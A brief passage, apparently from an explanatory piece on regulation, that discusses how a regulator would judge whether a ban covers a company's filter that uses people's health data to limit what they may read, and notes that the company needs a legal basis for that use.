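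The regulator therefore needs the review's findings on whether the filter harms anyone before she can tell whether the ban applies. If the reviewers found no serious harm, she would have to look to other laws, such as those on health data, research and medical devices. The company needs a legal basis for using someone's health data to decide what that person may read, whether or not the result is good for them.
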